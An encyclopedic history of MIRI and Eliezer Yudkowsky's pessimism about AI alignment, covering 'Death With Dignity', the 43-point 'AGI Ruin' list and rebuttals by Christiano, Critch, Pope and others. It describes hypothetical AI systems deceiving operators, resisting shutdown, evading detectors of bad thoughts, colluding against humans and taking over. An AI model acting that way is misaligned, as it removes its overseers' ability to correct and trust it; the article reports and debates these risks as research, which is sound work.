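# Yudkowsky and MIRI's turn to near-certain doom and the call to shut down AI development

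## From MIRI's failed research push to "Death With Dignity", 2020 to April 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has argued since the early 2000s that AI more capable than people could destroy humanity. In 2000, he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Nate Soares, the other central figure in this history, became its executive director in 2015, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For most of its existence, MIRI treated the danger as a technical problem that its researchers might help to solve. In December 2020, Soares reported that the institute's main research effort had largely failed. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem, and in 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide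 halt to the training of more powerful systems. Many of his critics accept that the problem is hard but reject the claims that disaster is nearly certain and that a halt is the right response.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its builders intend. It matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Two ideas named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom explain why Yudkowsky and Soares expect trouble by default. Orthogonality is the thesis that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that most goals give an agent reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown. For example, an AI with the task of proving theorems can prove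 more of them if it has more computers, and can't prove any if it is switched off.

According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed, contrary to the orthogonality thesis, that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. Orthogonality alone shows only that a dangerous superintelligence is possible. Much of the later dispute is about which goals real training methods produce.

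### The research push that failed

From 2013 MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an idealised reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to a more engineering-heavy programme and kept the results private by default. MIRI described the programme and the reasons for it in a 2018 post. Soares judged the programme a failure in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020).

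Most modern AI is trained by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time until the system's outputs score well. Nobody designs the resulting reasoning, and it is hard to work out from the numbers. MIRI's researchers wanted a different route to powerful AI. They looked for new low-level foundations for optimisation and for parts of cognition that people could inspect, hoping that a system built on these could be aligned.

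In December 2019 they felt they were making steady progress, though the concrete results disappointed them. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory. They lost hope partly because the work was slow. Soares thought alignment had to be solved before AGI arrived, so it was worth dropping a line of research that moved too slowly in favor of one with a real chance of finishing in time. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and some moved to other experiments. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter and told donors it would make its case once its plans were more solid.

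Outsiders never saw most of the work, so it is hard to judge how much its failure shows about alignment in general. One small group's failure to find a way around deep learning is weak evidence about whether other people can align deep learning systems. MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about that too, but they had been before the failure, and MIRI presented that judgment as separate from the one about its own research. In 2020 they lost their own alternative as well. Agent foundations research continued, as did some public theoretical work, including Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may lie outside all of one's hypotheses. Years later, a MIRI employee giving a personal view in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* described a research push of "2020/2021" as the right bet, but one that had produced essentially nothing.

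### The 2021 conversations

In November 2021 MIRI began publishing transcripts of long online discussions between Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers. In one of the first, Yudkowsky took questions from anonymous colleagues about what anyone could usefully do. When one asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were dictator, he first answered that he didn't know. "I consider the present gameboard to look incredibly grim," he wrote, in a passage that MIRI later quoted, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could prepare for a "miracle", meaning a favourable surprise that broke his model of the situation. He wanted one concrete thing, the ability to run sizeable machine-learning projects in secret with trustworthy staff, but he did not know how to build it.

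Yudkowsky was just as pessimistic about his colleagues. He said researchers liked projects that they knew would succeed and lead to a publishable paper, which ruled out real research from the start. He made partial exceptions for Paul Christiano and Chris Olah. He thought Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had ideas that were wrong but at least foundational. He expected Olah, a pioneer in interpreting the internal workings of neural networks, to get far too little done far too late.

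In another conversation, he explained why he expected early warnings to fail. Before any AI understood its situation well enough to plot against its operators, a weaker one would understand a little and learn to avoid whatever the operators marked as bad. The operators would mistake this improvement for success. Even if they recognised it as a danger sign and stopped, they would not know how to fix the system, and a less careful group would carry on.

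Christiano disputed the picture of progress behind this. He expected AI to improve fairly continuously, with heavy investment and large economic effects well before any system could overpower humanity. Yudkowsky expected more abrupt steps, in which a new idea, rather than just a bigger budget, suddenly makes a range of abilities possible. Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's research communications, later defended Yudkowsky's view by saying that AGI is an invention and that inventions go from not working to working. He added that general ability spreads, so a machine that can multiply two-digit and four-digit numbers can probably multiply three-digit ones. The disagreement matters for safety because gradual progress would let researchers practise on systems that are like the dangerous ones but cannot yet kill anyone.

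The two men had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky listed events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he himself was, among them a doubling of the world economy within four years and a training run costing $10 trillion, all before the end of the world. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth but did not expect a $10 trillion run until after the main danger. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms. Christiano gave less than 8% to an AI winning a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits and with a system built beforehand. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%, later fixed at 16%. Christiano also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, normally number 6.

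Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. A gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by one bit, because he had given it twice the probability that Christiano had. No gold would favour Christiano by about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano said in advance that losing would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to about 50%.

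Yudkowsky won when systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Earlier that year Christiano had confirmed, on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that the system had to exist before the contest. The market resolved to yes with his agreement. Both systems failed on problem 6, so the result did not count against Christiano's 4% forecast. Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medals revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do and the sixth was far harder.

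The bet is weak evidence about doom. Christiano had warned that it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and he regretted being on the contrarian side. It does count against confidence that AI would be slow to reach such milestones, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone can align the systems that reach them.

### The pivotal act

If alignment is hard and many groups are trying to build AGI, one careful group is not enough. Yudkowsky argued that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. MIRI's answer was the pivotal act, a single large action, done with an aligned AI, that stops anyone else from building a lethal one. The stock example is an AI that melts the world's graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs. People at MIRI used it to show how powerful the act would have to be, not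 as a plan. The approach was attractive because a group would only need an AI it could trust with a single job, rather than with the whole future. Soares later advised laboratories to pick whichever sufficient act was easiest to align. In 2024, MIRI wrote that until recently it had put much more hope in this general kind of solution than in an international agreement.

On 19 April 2022 Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher who had earlier worked at MIRI, attacked the intention to carry out a pivotal act as much as the act itself. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, asked readers to picture a company that plans for years to shut down its competitors by force, through hacking, tiny robots that wreck hardware, media campaigns or threats. He argued that such a company would have to hire people who tolerate hostility towards everyone else, and that other institutions would not want to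 work with it. As it grew, its members would begin to suspect each other of disloyalty, and once it held a powerful technology it would be under pressure to use it before somebody intervened. Word would also get out as staff changed jobs. Rival laboratories would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would race harder and take more risks.

Critch agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that a safe first project does not protect the world if unsafe ones continue. He denied that the first project must therefore stop the others itself. He argued that well before AGI, a company will have surprising abilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who doubted them, and that those outsiders can help bring in regulation. Critch even favoured developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency, so long as AI companies were not planning to use them themselves.

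The sharpest reply came from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. He argued that governments had seen frightening demonstrations of gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, and had not banned it, even though it is an easier case because everyone knows what a plague is and no giant industry depends on the work. Critch answered that Wentworth was weighing the act while ignoring what happens on the way to it. Wentworth accepted that there were drawbacks but said Critch had never compared them with the difficulty of getting the major governments to act together. That complaint is fair, though Wentworth also gave no support for his own estimate that going alone raises the chance of success by orders of magnitude. Another commenter raised a technical problem: any group that melted the world's chips would make an enemy of every government,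 and an AI that could defeat their armed forces and then stop them from rebuilding the factories might be almost as hard to align as one fit to run the world.

Critch (2022) returned to the subject in June with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposing that many people and institutions could bring about the change through many smaller acts. MIRI's Bensinger replied that he welcomed this as an option but thought most of humanity's hope lay in someone carrying out a pivotal act. He argued that even a person who put only a 10% chance on needing one should not want to make the idea unspeakable. He also worried that plans with more actors and steps have more places to fail and make flaws harder to see. A commenter on that post paraphrased Yudkowsky as objecting that Critch's example of a gentler route, an "AI immune system", also went beyond what is politically acceptable.

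### "Death With Dignity"

In the title of a post on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had adopted "Death With Dignity" as its new strategy. He opens the post by claiming that humanity will not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that survival is therefore unattainable. To support this, he imagines that Olah's methods one day let someone at DeepMind report that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what to do, but nobody knows, because detecting such a plan does not show anyone how to build a system without one. The evidence is uncertain and competitors are close behind, so the managers continue, and the worrying signal soon disappears.

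Yudkowsky wrote that in that position it is hard to stay motivated by the chance of success, since doubling it takes it "from 0% to 0%". He proposed working for dignity instead, which he measured in humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the log odds in base 2 are log₂(p/(1−p)), so each doubling of the odds, p/(1−p), adds one bit.

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% moves the odds from 1:999 to 1:499, and raising it from 50% to 67% moves them from 1:1 to about 2:1. Each change roughly doubles the odds and so adds about one bit, although the first is a gain of 0.1 percentage points and the second a gain of 17. With log odds as the measure, people therefore still have something to achieve when survival is very unlikely, but the same achievement would save far more expected lives when the chance is near 50%. Yudkowsky accepted that consequence, saying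 he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival looked more like 50%, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

One commenter objected that log odds are an incoherent goal. Someone maximising dignity would choose a flat 0.5% chance of survival over an even gamble between 0.1% and 1%, because the gamble's average log odds correspond to only about 0.32%, even though its overall chance of survival is higher, at 0.55%. Such a person might also avoid learning facts that could move the estimate either way. A reply in the discussion drew an analogy with gambling, where a bettor who expects many more rounds should stake only part of the bankroll and refuse a slightly favourable bet that risks ruin. On this reading, dignity is a rule of thumb for the short run, and the long-run aim is still to maximise the probability of survival.

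Most of the post is questions and answers about how to behave, and much of it is directed against desperate schemes. One imagined questioner argued that, since everyone dies if a certain plan is unworkable, people may as well assume that it works. Yudkowsky replied that nobody stops at one such assumption, and that someone who makes three, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of one in a thousand. He allowed that an expected-value argument might justify a single improbable assumption, once. But he thought that in most of the worlds where people survive, they had kept an accurate picture of a bad situation and were ready when something unexpectedly went right. He also wrote that in a field this untested, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has in practice no chance.

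He rejected lying for similar reasons. If good people lie to keep others calm, he argued, others can't learn anything from what they say, and good people can no longer coordinate with outsiders or with one another. His example of breaking ethical rules was robbing a bank to give money to the poor. He thought someone who reasons well about consequences would see that the robbery would not turn out well, while someone who sees only the money reaching the poor should stop calculating utilities and follow ordinary moral intuition. He also wrote that dignity did not mean giving up, since that would hardly improve the odds of survival.

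### How readers took it

The highest-voted comment, from the pseudonymous user AI_WAIFU, rejected the framing with an obscenity. The commenter wrote that, whatever the true odds, making dignified death the goal amounted emotionally to surrender, and that nobody would fight as hard for it as for a future worth having. Jeffrey Ladish made a milder version of the complaint in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). In the card game Magic: The Gathering, "outs" are the draws that could still win the game for a player who is losing badly, and the player works out what they are and plays as though one will come. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a better name, since "dying with dignity" suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing so often that every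 plan would fail.

Readers of his post pointed out that people facing AI do not know their outs the way a card player who knows the deck does. Anyone who mistakes a reckless plan for the only one may ruin chances that others had. Yudkowsky's slogan at least encourages caution. One defender added that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified even when they cannot tell which is more likely to succeed.

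Other readers challenged the pessimism itself. Kosoy, whose work MIRI had singled out in 2020, thought MIRI had relied too much on logic and neglected learning theory, and she expected a fairly good theory of deep learning within about a decade. Yudkowsky disputed her account of MIRI's history, saying it had chosen topics where precise formal standards could expose a wrong answer. Another reader accepted that alignment would fail, concluded that people should make sure nobody builds AGI, and gave a serious policy effort better than even odds of success. People who replied again brought up gain-of-function research.

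Many people did not know how to take the post, because it appeared on April Fool's Day and its last answer plays with the idea that it is all a joke. Ladish noted that Yudkowsky had said nearly all of it on other days. Bensinger then posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. He wrote that only the title and the last answer were jokes, and that the "0%" was imprecise but the pessimism was sincere. MIRI had not given up and did not require its staff to share the outlook. Soares had already been pessimistic in 2014, when the *Financial Times* reported that he gave adequate safeguards a 5% chance, though he was more hopeful for a time afterwards. One reader complained that Yudkowsky kept asserting an extreme probability without explaining how he had reached it. Bensinger objected to holding high estimates to a stricter standard than low ones. The reader's complaint had some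 force, because the April post gives little of the underlying argument, which Yudkowsky did not set out until June.

Bensinger also corrected the belief that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below 5%. He cited a survey he had run in 2021, whose second question asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been, as a result of AI systems not doing or optimising what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Five MIRI researchers answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The question covers more than extinction, since a future in which people survive but lose most of what they might have had would also count. Five answers may not represent the team, as Bensinger said, but they vary widely, with the lowest and highest more than four and a half bits apart in log odds.

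## "AGI Ruin" and the replies of alignment researchers, June 2022 onward

In June, Yudkowsky (2022) supplied the missing argument in *AGI Ruin*, which set out 43 numbered points to explain why he expected AGI to kill everyone. He called it a poorly organised list of rants, and published it because his attempts at a better one had failed. The first nine points concern the strategic situation, the next 27 the technical difficulties, and the last seven the people working on alignment.

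### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky's standard for success was low. He would have accepted an AGI that carried out one sufficiently large task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counted alignment as solved if anyone survived. He did not ask for a proof of safety or for an AI with exactly human values. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in making an AGI less than certain to kill everyone, and that a little more effort would then probably bring the risk under 5%.

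Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible in principle. He thought that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared the missing knowledge to an advance in neural networks. For decades researchers mostly used a formula called the sigmoid to set how strongly each unit responds, although it passes training signals badly through many layers. Its later replacement, max(x, 0), is simpler and works much better. Yudkowsky expected people to have only the equivalent of sigmoids when they faced their first dangerous AI. He thought ordinary science could solve the problem given a century and unlimited retries, but he denied that humanity was on course to solve it in time and on the first critical try, meaning the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone.

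### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky began with how capable AI might become (points 1 and 2). AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and he saw no reason for general ability to stop at the human level either. He thought a sufficiently capable system could overpower humanity, and his usual example was a system that uses nanotechnology to kill everyone at once.

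People would have to align such a system on the first critical try and under a time limit (points 3 to 5). They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but not from a mistake that kills everyone. The time limit comes from competition. Yudkowsky supposed that two years after the leading group could destroy the world, five others could too, and that weaker and weaker groups would follow. If all the powerful groups held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. In 2022 he mentioned such a stop only as a qualification. Building a weak, safe AI, which he compared to a sponge, does not help, because it would not stop somebody else from building a strong one.

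Yudkowsky concluded that someone must use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops everyone else from building an unaligned one (point 6). He argued that no weak AI could do this, because people would need AI only for an act they couldn't work out themselves, and any AI able to do it would be too powerful to be harmless (point 7). He added that an AI's abilities extend beyond the tasks it was built for, just as an algorithm that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones (point 8).

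Points 10 to 15 concern training. Developers normally let an AI act, score the results and adjust it. They can't do this with the most dangerous actions, because if the AI kills its operators, nobody is left to correct it. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones, a change researchers call a distribution shift. Some problems may not appear in safe conditions. For example, a weak system never has a real opportunity to take over. Another problem is that an AI may behave well in order to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky reasoned that if this problem is about average in how early it appears, around half of the others will appear only after it. Developers could provoke these problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all of them and find solutions that still worked when the problems arose outside it. If the AI's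 abilities rose quickly, many safeguards might fail at about the same time.

Yudkowsky argued that accurate scoring would not be enough either (point 16). Natural selection scored human ancestors on inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives passed on. Yet people want food, sex and other things that correlated with fitness in the ancestral environment, rather than fitness itself, and once they were clever enough they invented contraception. Yudkowsky inferred that training an AI on a goal does not give the AI that goal. He gave the case great weight because it is the only one in which optimisation has produced general intelligence. It shows that optimisation can miss its target, but a single case can't show how often a process that people design and supervise would do so.

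Yudkowsky added that nobody knew how to install a chosen goal in an AI or verify that it was there (points 17 and 19). He considered human approval a poor substitute, because raters make systematic errors and an AI can win approval by deceiving or replacing them (points 18 and 20). He thought an AI that truly maximised approval would kill the people giving it.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI's abilities generalise further than its alignment, which he called the central result (points 21 and 22). Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that fits the developers' wishes in every test and departs from them elsewhere. He also thought that general intelligence had a fairly simple core that training could find, and that alignment had no such core.

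One way around this is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off (points 23 and 24). But because of instrumental convergence, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown. MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without seeking it. Yudkowsky compared the task to training a system that has learned arithmetic to say that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer in training but abandon it on unfamiliar problems. The other way is to build an AI that wants what humanity would want on reflection, and so needs no off switch. Yudkowsky thought that goal too complicated to teach on a first attempt, and considered corrigibility less hopeless.

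Yudkowsky did not expect that inspecting an AI's internals or outputs would make it safe (points 25 to 33). He argued that nobody could tell from the numbers inside a network whether it was plotting and, as he had in April, that detecting a plot would not show anyone how to build a system without one. Training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts would partly improve its thoughts and partly produce bad ones that the detector missed. People could not fully check its outputs either, because the AI would be useful precisely for finding plans they could not, and it might choose its outputs to deceive them. He also did not think AIs could police one another, because sufficiently intelligent ones could make a deal that excluded humans (points 34 and 35).

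The last seven points are mostly complaints. Yudkowsky repeated his charge that researchers preferred safe, publishable projects. He added that the field had no plan, and that still having to write the list himself was a bad sign. Despite their tone, these points are important to his near-certainty of doom, because he had granted that alignment is possible and so also needed a reason to think that nobody would find the solution in time.

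### Soares and the sharp left turn

Two posts by Soares developed points 21 and 22. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he used "sharp left turn" for the point at which an AI's abilities generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He compared ability to a well that AIs slide into under many kinds of training, because the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking apply almost everywhere. An AI can slide in with almost any goal, and no second well pulls that goal towards what its developers want. The slide also undermines earlier safeguards, since a more capable system has more use for strategies such as avoiding shutdown.

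Soares's example is an imaginary company called OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs follow objectives stated in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy, but then one system takes the "sharp left turn". In the new conditions it still avoids wishful thinking, as it was trained to, but it no longer accepts being shut down. Soares did not assume that the AI would redesign itself, because humans had outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

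The theory is hard to test before the turn. Soares said in advance that an AI's good answers to moral questions would not count against it, and conceded that current sceptics might remain unconvinced until it was too late. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems passing certain ability milestones without a turn, though he could not specify which milestones. This doesn't make the theory false, but if most of the early evidence fits both his view and his critics', it can't justify near-certainty in either.

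In a follow-up post, Soares reviewed other people's research plans and argued that most of them did not address the sharp left turn. One proposal was to build truthful AIs and ask them whether they were plotting. He replied that nobody knew how to make an AI's goal survive the turn, even if the goal was to make diamonds, a much simpler concept than truth. Another proposal was to train a second system to report what an AI knows. Soares expected the AI to start thinking in concepts that the second system could not decode. He compared the second system to a brain scanner that reads an animal's vision well but fails on its descendants' abstract mathematics.

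Vivek Hebbar, another researcher, had put perhaps the most direct objection to Soares: if the scoring is right, every step of training should make the AI a little more capable and a little better aligned. Soares answered that many of the gains in ability might come from sources other than training, much as modern people owe many of their abilities to culture and textbooks rather than genes. The objection is therefore stronger if developers' own training continues to produce most of those gains.

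Soares considered alignment a problem of normal scientific difficulty that hardly anyone was attacking, and predicted "death by problem not assailed". He made exceptions for Wentworth's work on whether different minds form the same concepts and for some theoretical work that MIRI supported. He wrote that he would begin to think the odds favourable if two hundred people were working on a hundred largely independent attempts. He saw good enough global coordination as another way to win, but thought the world was nowhere near it and would still need technical solutions.

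### Christiano's reply

Christiano's (2022) *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published on 19 June, opened with 19 points of agreement. He accepted that AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup and without any warning that people agreed on. He agreed that training an AI to maximise a reward does not generally make it want the reward, and that an AI will learn how the world works more reliably than it learns to be nice. He thought no existing plan was likely to work without much revision, and he expected an agreement not to build powerful AI to be very difficult. In the comments, he put the risk of such disempowerment at about 20%, and the risk of extinction a little lower.

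Christiano's first objection was that Yudkowsky often blurred the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn from experiments and smaller failures before it. Christiano agreed with the first claim but thought people could still learn a great deal beforehand. He thought the problem was much harder for institutions because nothing forces them to solve alignment before selling valuable AI, but that this didn't make the scientific problem so much harder.

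Christiano also rejected the claim in points 10 to 12 that a weak system's good behaviour must carry over to a vastly stronger one in a single leap. He argued that developers keep training their systems as ability rises, and that training would select against an AI that hid its abilities because it would score badly. He expected early powerful systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects alongside people. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research as well. This would not guarantee a solution, but people would have AI's help before AI became lethal.

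Christiano disputed point 30, arguing that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this argument by asking whether people could check the plans of someone as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them. Most experience of checking comes from work by people who aren't trying to fool the checker, so it supports Christiano less when the AI is already deceptive.

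He proposed replacing the evolution analogy with animal breeding, since breeders, unlike natural selection, choose the traits they want and watch for them. If people had bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, he thought, the result would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it might break down only far beyond present human abilities. He called this conclusion tentative. He also thought MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility showed little, because society had spent so little effort on the problem. Overall, he judged that Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but asserted far more than they supported.

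In December 2023 a theorist closer to MIRI's approach answered several of these points, arguing that experiments are most useful when a theory shows how to extrapolate from them, and that no such theory existed. AI might also speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, because success at capabilities is easier to define and train for. Breeding differs from AI alignment, the theorist argued, because friendly humans already exist to breed from, while no aligned superhuman AI exists. The theorist also recalled Yudkowsky's comparison with a rocket, in which an overlooked factor is much more likely to cause an explosion than to save fuel. The comparison supports caution, but it assumes that survival is a narrow target, which is part of the dispute. Even so, the theorist agreed that Yudkowsky was often overconfident.

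The text of "AGI Ruin" supports Yudkowsky against Christiano's objection to point 13. Christiano argued that people could study deceptive AI in advance, but Yudkowsky had allowed for that in the same paragraph and doubted only that people would anticipate every problem and solve it in time.

In another exchange, about point 19, a researcher objected that human genes somehow use fairly crude rewards to produce people who care about dogs and other people, not just about their own sensations. A respondent agreed that this shows minds can come to value things in the outside world, but said it does not show that a designer can choose which things, as alignment requires. Another commenter had written a list of disagreements when Yudkowsky's post appeared but kept it private. Yudkowsky asked why, and worried that people feared a hostile reception. Several commenters answered that his condescension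 was a large part of the reason.

### The DeepMind survey

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022) collected the views of eight team members on the list. They anonymously rated how far they agreed with the points and added comments. All had previously read the original, but some based their ratings on short summaries. The organisers noted that people often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and a single rating could not show both.

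| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Most agreement | AI will not stop at the human level (1); an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over (2); abilities spill over into unwanted areas (8); some problems appear only in dangerous settings (14); training on a goal does not instil it (16); no reliable signal shows whether an output is aligned (18); corrigibility runs against goal pursuit (23); an AI searches options people cannot foresee (28); human weaknesses make containment difficult (36) |
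| Most disagreement | A pivotal act is necessary (6); researchers confuse two unworkable routes to alignment (24); Yudkowsky cannot train others to notice lethal problems unprompted (39); a surviving world would have a plan by now (42) |

The team split over many other points, including whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI (4), whether a weak AI could do enough to end the period of danger (7), whether abilities generalise further than alignment (21 and 22) and whether people could check a sufficiently powerful output (30). Yudkowsky needs his claims on these points to argue that ruin is nearly certain and not just a serious danger. The ratings can mislead, as the comments on point 23 show. Respondents agreed that corrigibility conflicts with pursuing a goal single-mindedly, but some thought developers could avoid building single-minded systems. On point 6, they accepted that somebody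 had to end the period of danger but did not think it would take one sudden act by a small group.

The survey covered only eight people from one company, so its results can't be generalised to the field. The organiser hoped that other groups would repeat it, but none appear to have done so. In a later review, the organiser thought that language models showed surprisingly little single-minded pursuit of goals for their level of ability. The organiser also thought that their skill at deception lagged somewhat behind their usefulness for alignment research, but warned that this lag could change.

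### How the list has aged

The central claim in points 21 and 22, that abilities generalise further than alignment, remains in dispute. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that human evolution is a poor analogy for AI development and proposed another, then set out the case that alignment generalises further. He traced the conflict partly to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI and how much it will act on its own, and he ended mostly pessimistic.

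In April 2026 a LessWrong user who was not an alignment researcher compared the whole list with four years of progress. The user still agreed with most of the points but thought events had matched Christiano's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. Companies were training AI on large numbers of short tasks and using it alongside people, much as Christiano had described. They had moved from one model to the next without the sudden jump in point 15, and never had to make GPT-3's safeguards work on a model several generations later. The systems accepted new instructions in the middle of a task, although point 23 might suggest they would resist. They outperformed the user at security research, yet the user could still understand everything they did, which seemed to count against point 30. The user complained that Yudkowsky's argument depended mostly on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful",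 and that he rarely made testable predictions.

Commenters replied that Yudkowsky had written about systems more capable than these. One pointed out that danger need not rise steadily with ability. Several models in a row might seem harmless, until one only slightly better could fool its tests and interfere with the training of its successors. Another argued that Anthropic's own reports gave weaker grounds for confidence as its models improved, because many of its checks relied on the models being unable to hide misalignment. If so, this bears directly on point 31, that people can't learn from an AI's behaviour what it wants to conceal. The user had not read the reports but found the argument plausible.

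The longest dispute was over point 8. The user argued that companies spend billions of dollars on training for particular skills because such training improves those skills much faster than others, so developers could train AI specifically to help with safety. A critic answered that nobody could push a model far ahead in one field without improving it generally, and that AI was much better at programming than at the conceptual research alignment needs. Another commenter cited recent work in which AI systems had found new ways to attack language models and automated research on how weaker models can supervise stronger ones. The critic did not consider these central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. The examples show AI contributing to safety research before it is lethal, as Christiano predicted, but they don't show that it can solve the hardest part.

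Other readers thought the user had been too generous to Christiano, who had lost the Olympiad bet. One reader who had spoken to Christiano a few days earlier reported that he now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year.

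## The case goes public and the TIME call for a shutdown, 2023

Yudkowsky wrote "AGI Ruin" for people who already followed the subject. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made a much larger audience curious about AI, and he began to address them in 2023. In February he appeared on Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency, in an episode called "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky". He argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity and used everyday comparisons to explain his technical points. He said that evolution gave people a taste for honey, strawberries and cooked gazelle, and that they then invented ice cream, which suits their taste buds better than anything their ancestors ate.

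At the end of March, Yudkowsky talked for more than three hours with Lex Fridman, a computer scientist with a popular interview podcast. He admitted that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was somewhat smarter than he had expected from the methods used to build it. To show how a machine might escape its operators, he asked Fridman to imagine being a fast mind shut in a box on a planet of very slow aliens. In April he gave a TED talk of about six minutes, asking for an international ban on large training runs, enforced by military action if necessary. He told the audience he did not expect to get one.

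### Pope's rebuttal

In March, Quintin Pope (2023) answered the Bankless interview claim by claim in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Pope worked on shard theory, which studies how people's values form and how a similar process might shape an AI's. He put the chance of doom at around 5%.

He mainly criticized the analogy with evolution. He divided every learning process into three levels. The top level sets how learning works, and it is the genome in people and the training code in an AI. The middle level stores what has been learned, in the connections between brain cells or in the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The bottom level applies that learning to the situation at hand, through the brain's momentary activity or the network's activations. Evolution changes the genome, but children do not inherit the skills or values their parents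 learned. By contrast, gradient descent changes the weights directly.

On this account, a modern person who likes ice cream is a new learner who grew up in new surroundings and was rewarded there for eating it, rather than a learner that behaved well in training and went wrong elsewhere. Pope thought that two learners trained on different data usually differ more than one learner does when it moves between settings, so he thought the analogy makes AI look less predictable than it is. He added that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them care about it, whereas an AI will presumably have a concept of human values while developers are still training it.

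Pope concluded from the ice cream example that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He said this would not be easy, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape nobody knows. Yudkowsky's objections to relying on human approval apply here too, because developers can withhold a reward only from bad actions they recognise.

Pope proposed human upbringing as a better model than evolution, because it is the only process known to produce values compatible with people's own. He noted that brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction, with relatively little reinforcement. He used the comparison to reject Yudkowsky's favourite test of alignment, having an AI copy a strawberry down to the cellular level without destroying the world. Pope argued that nobody could raise a child to care only about copying a strawberry, and that there are no examples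 of people doing so for an AI to learn from. He expected training to instil human values far more easily, because there are a great many examples of people acting on them.

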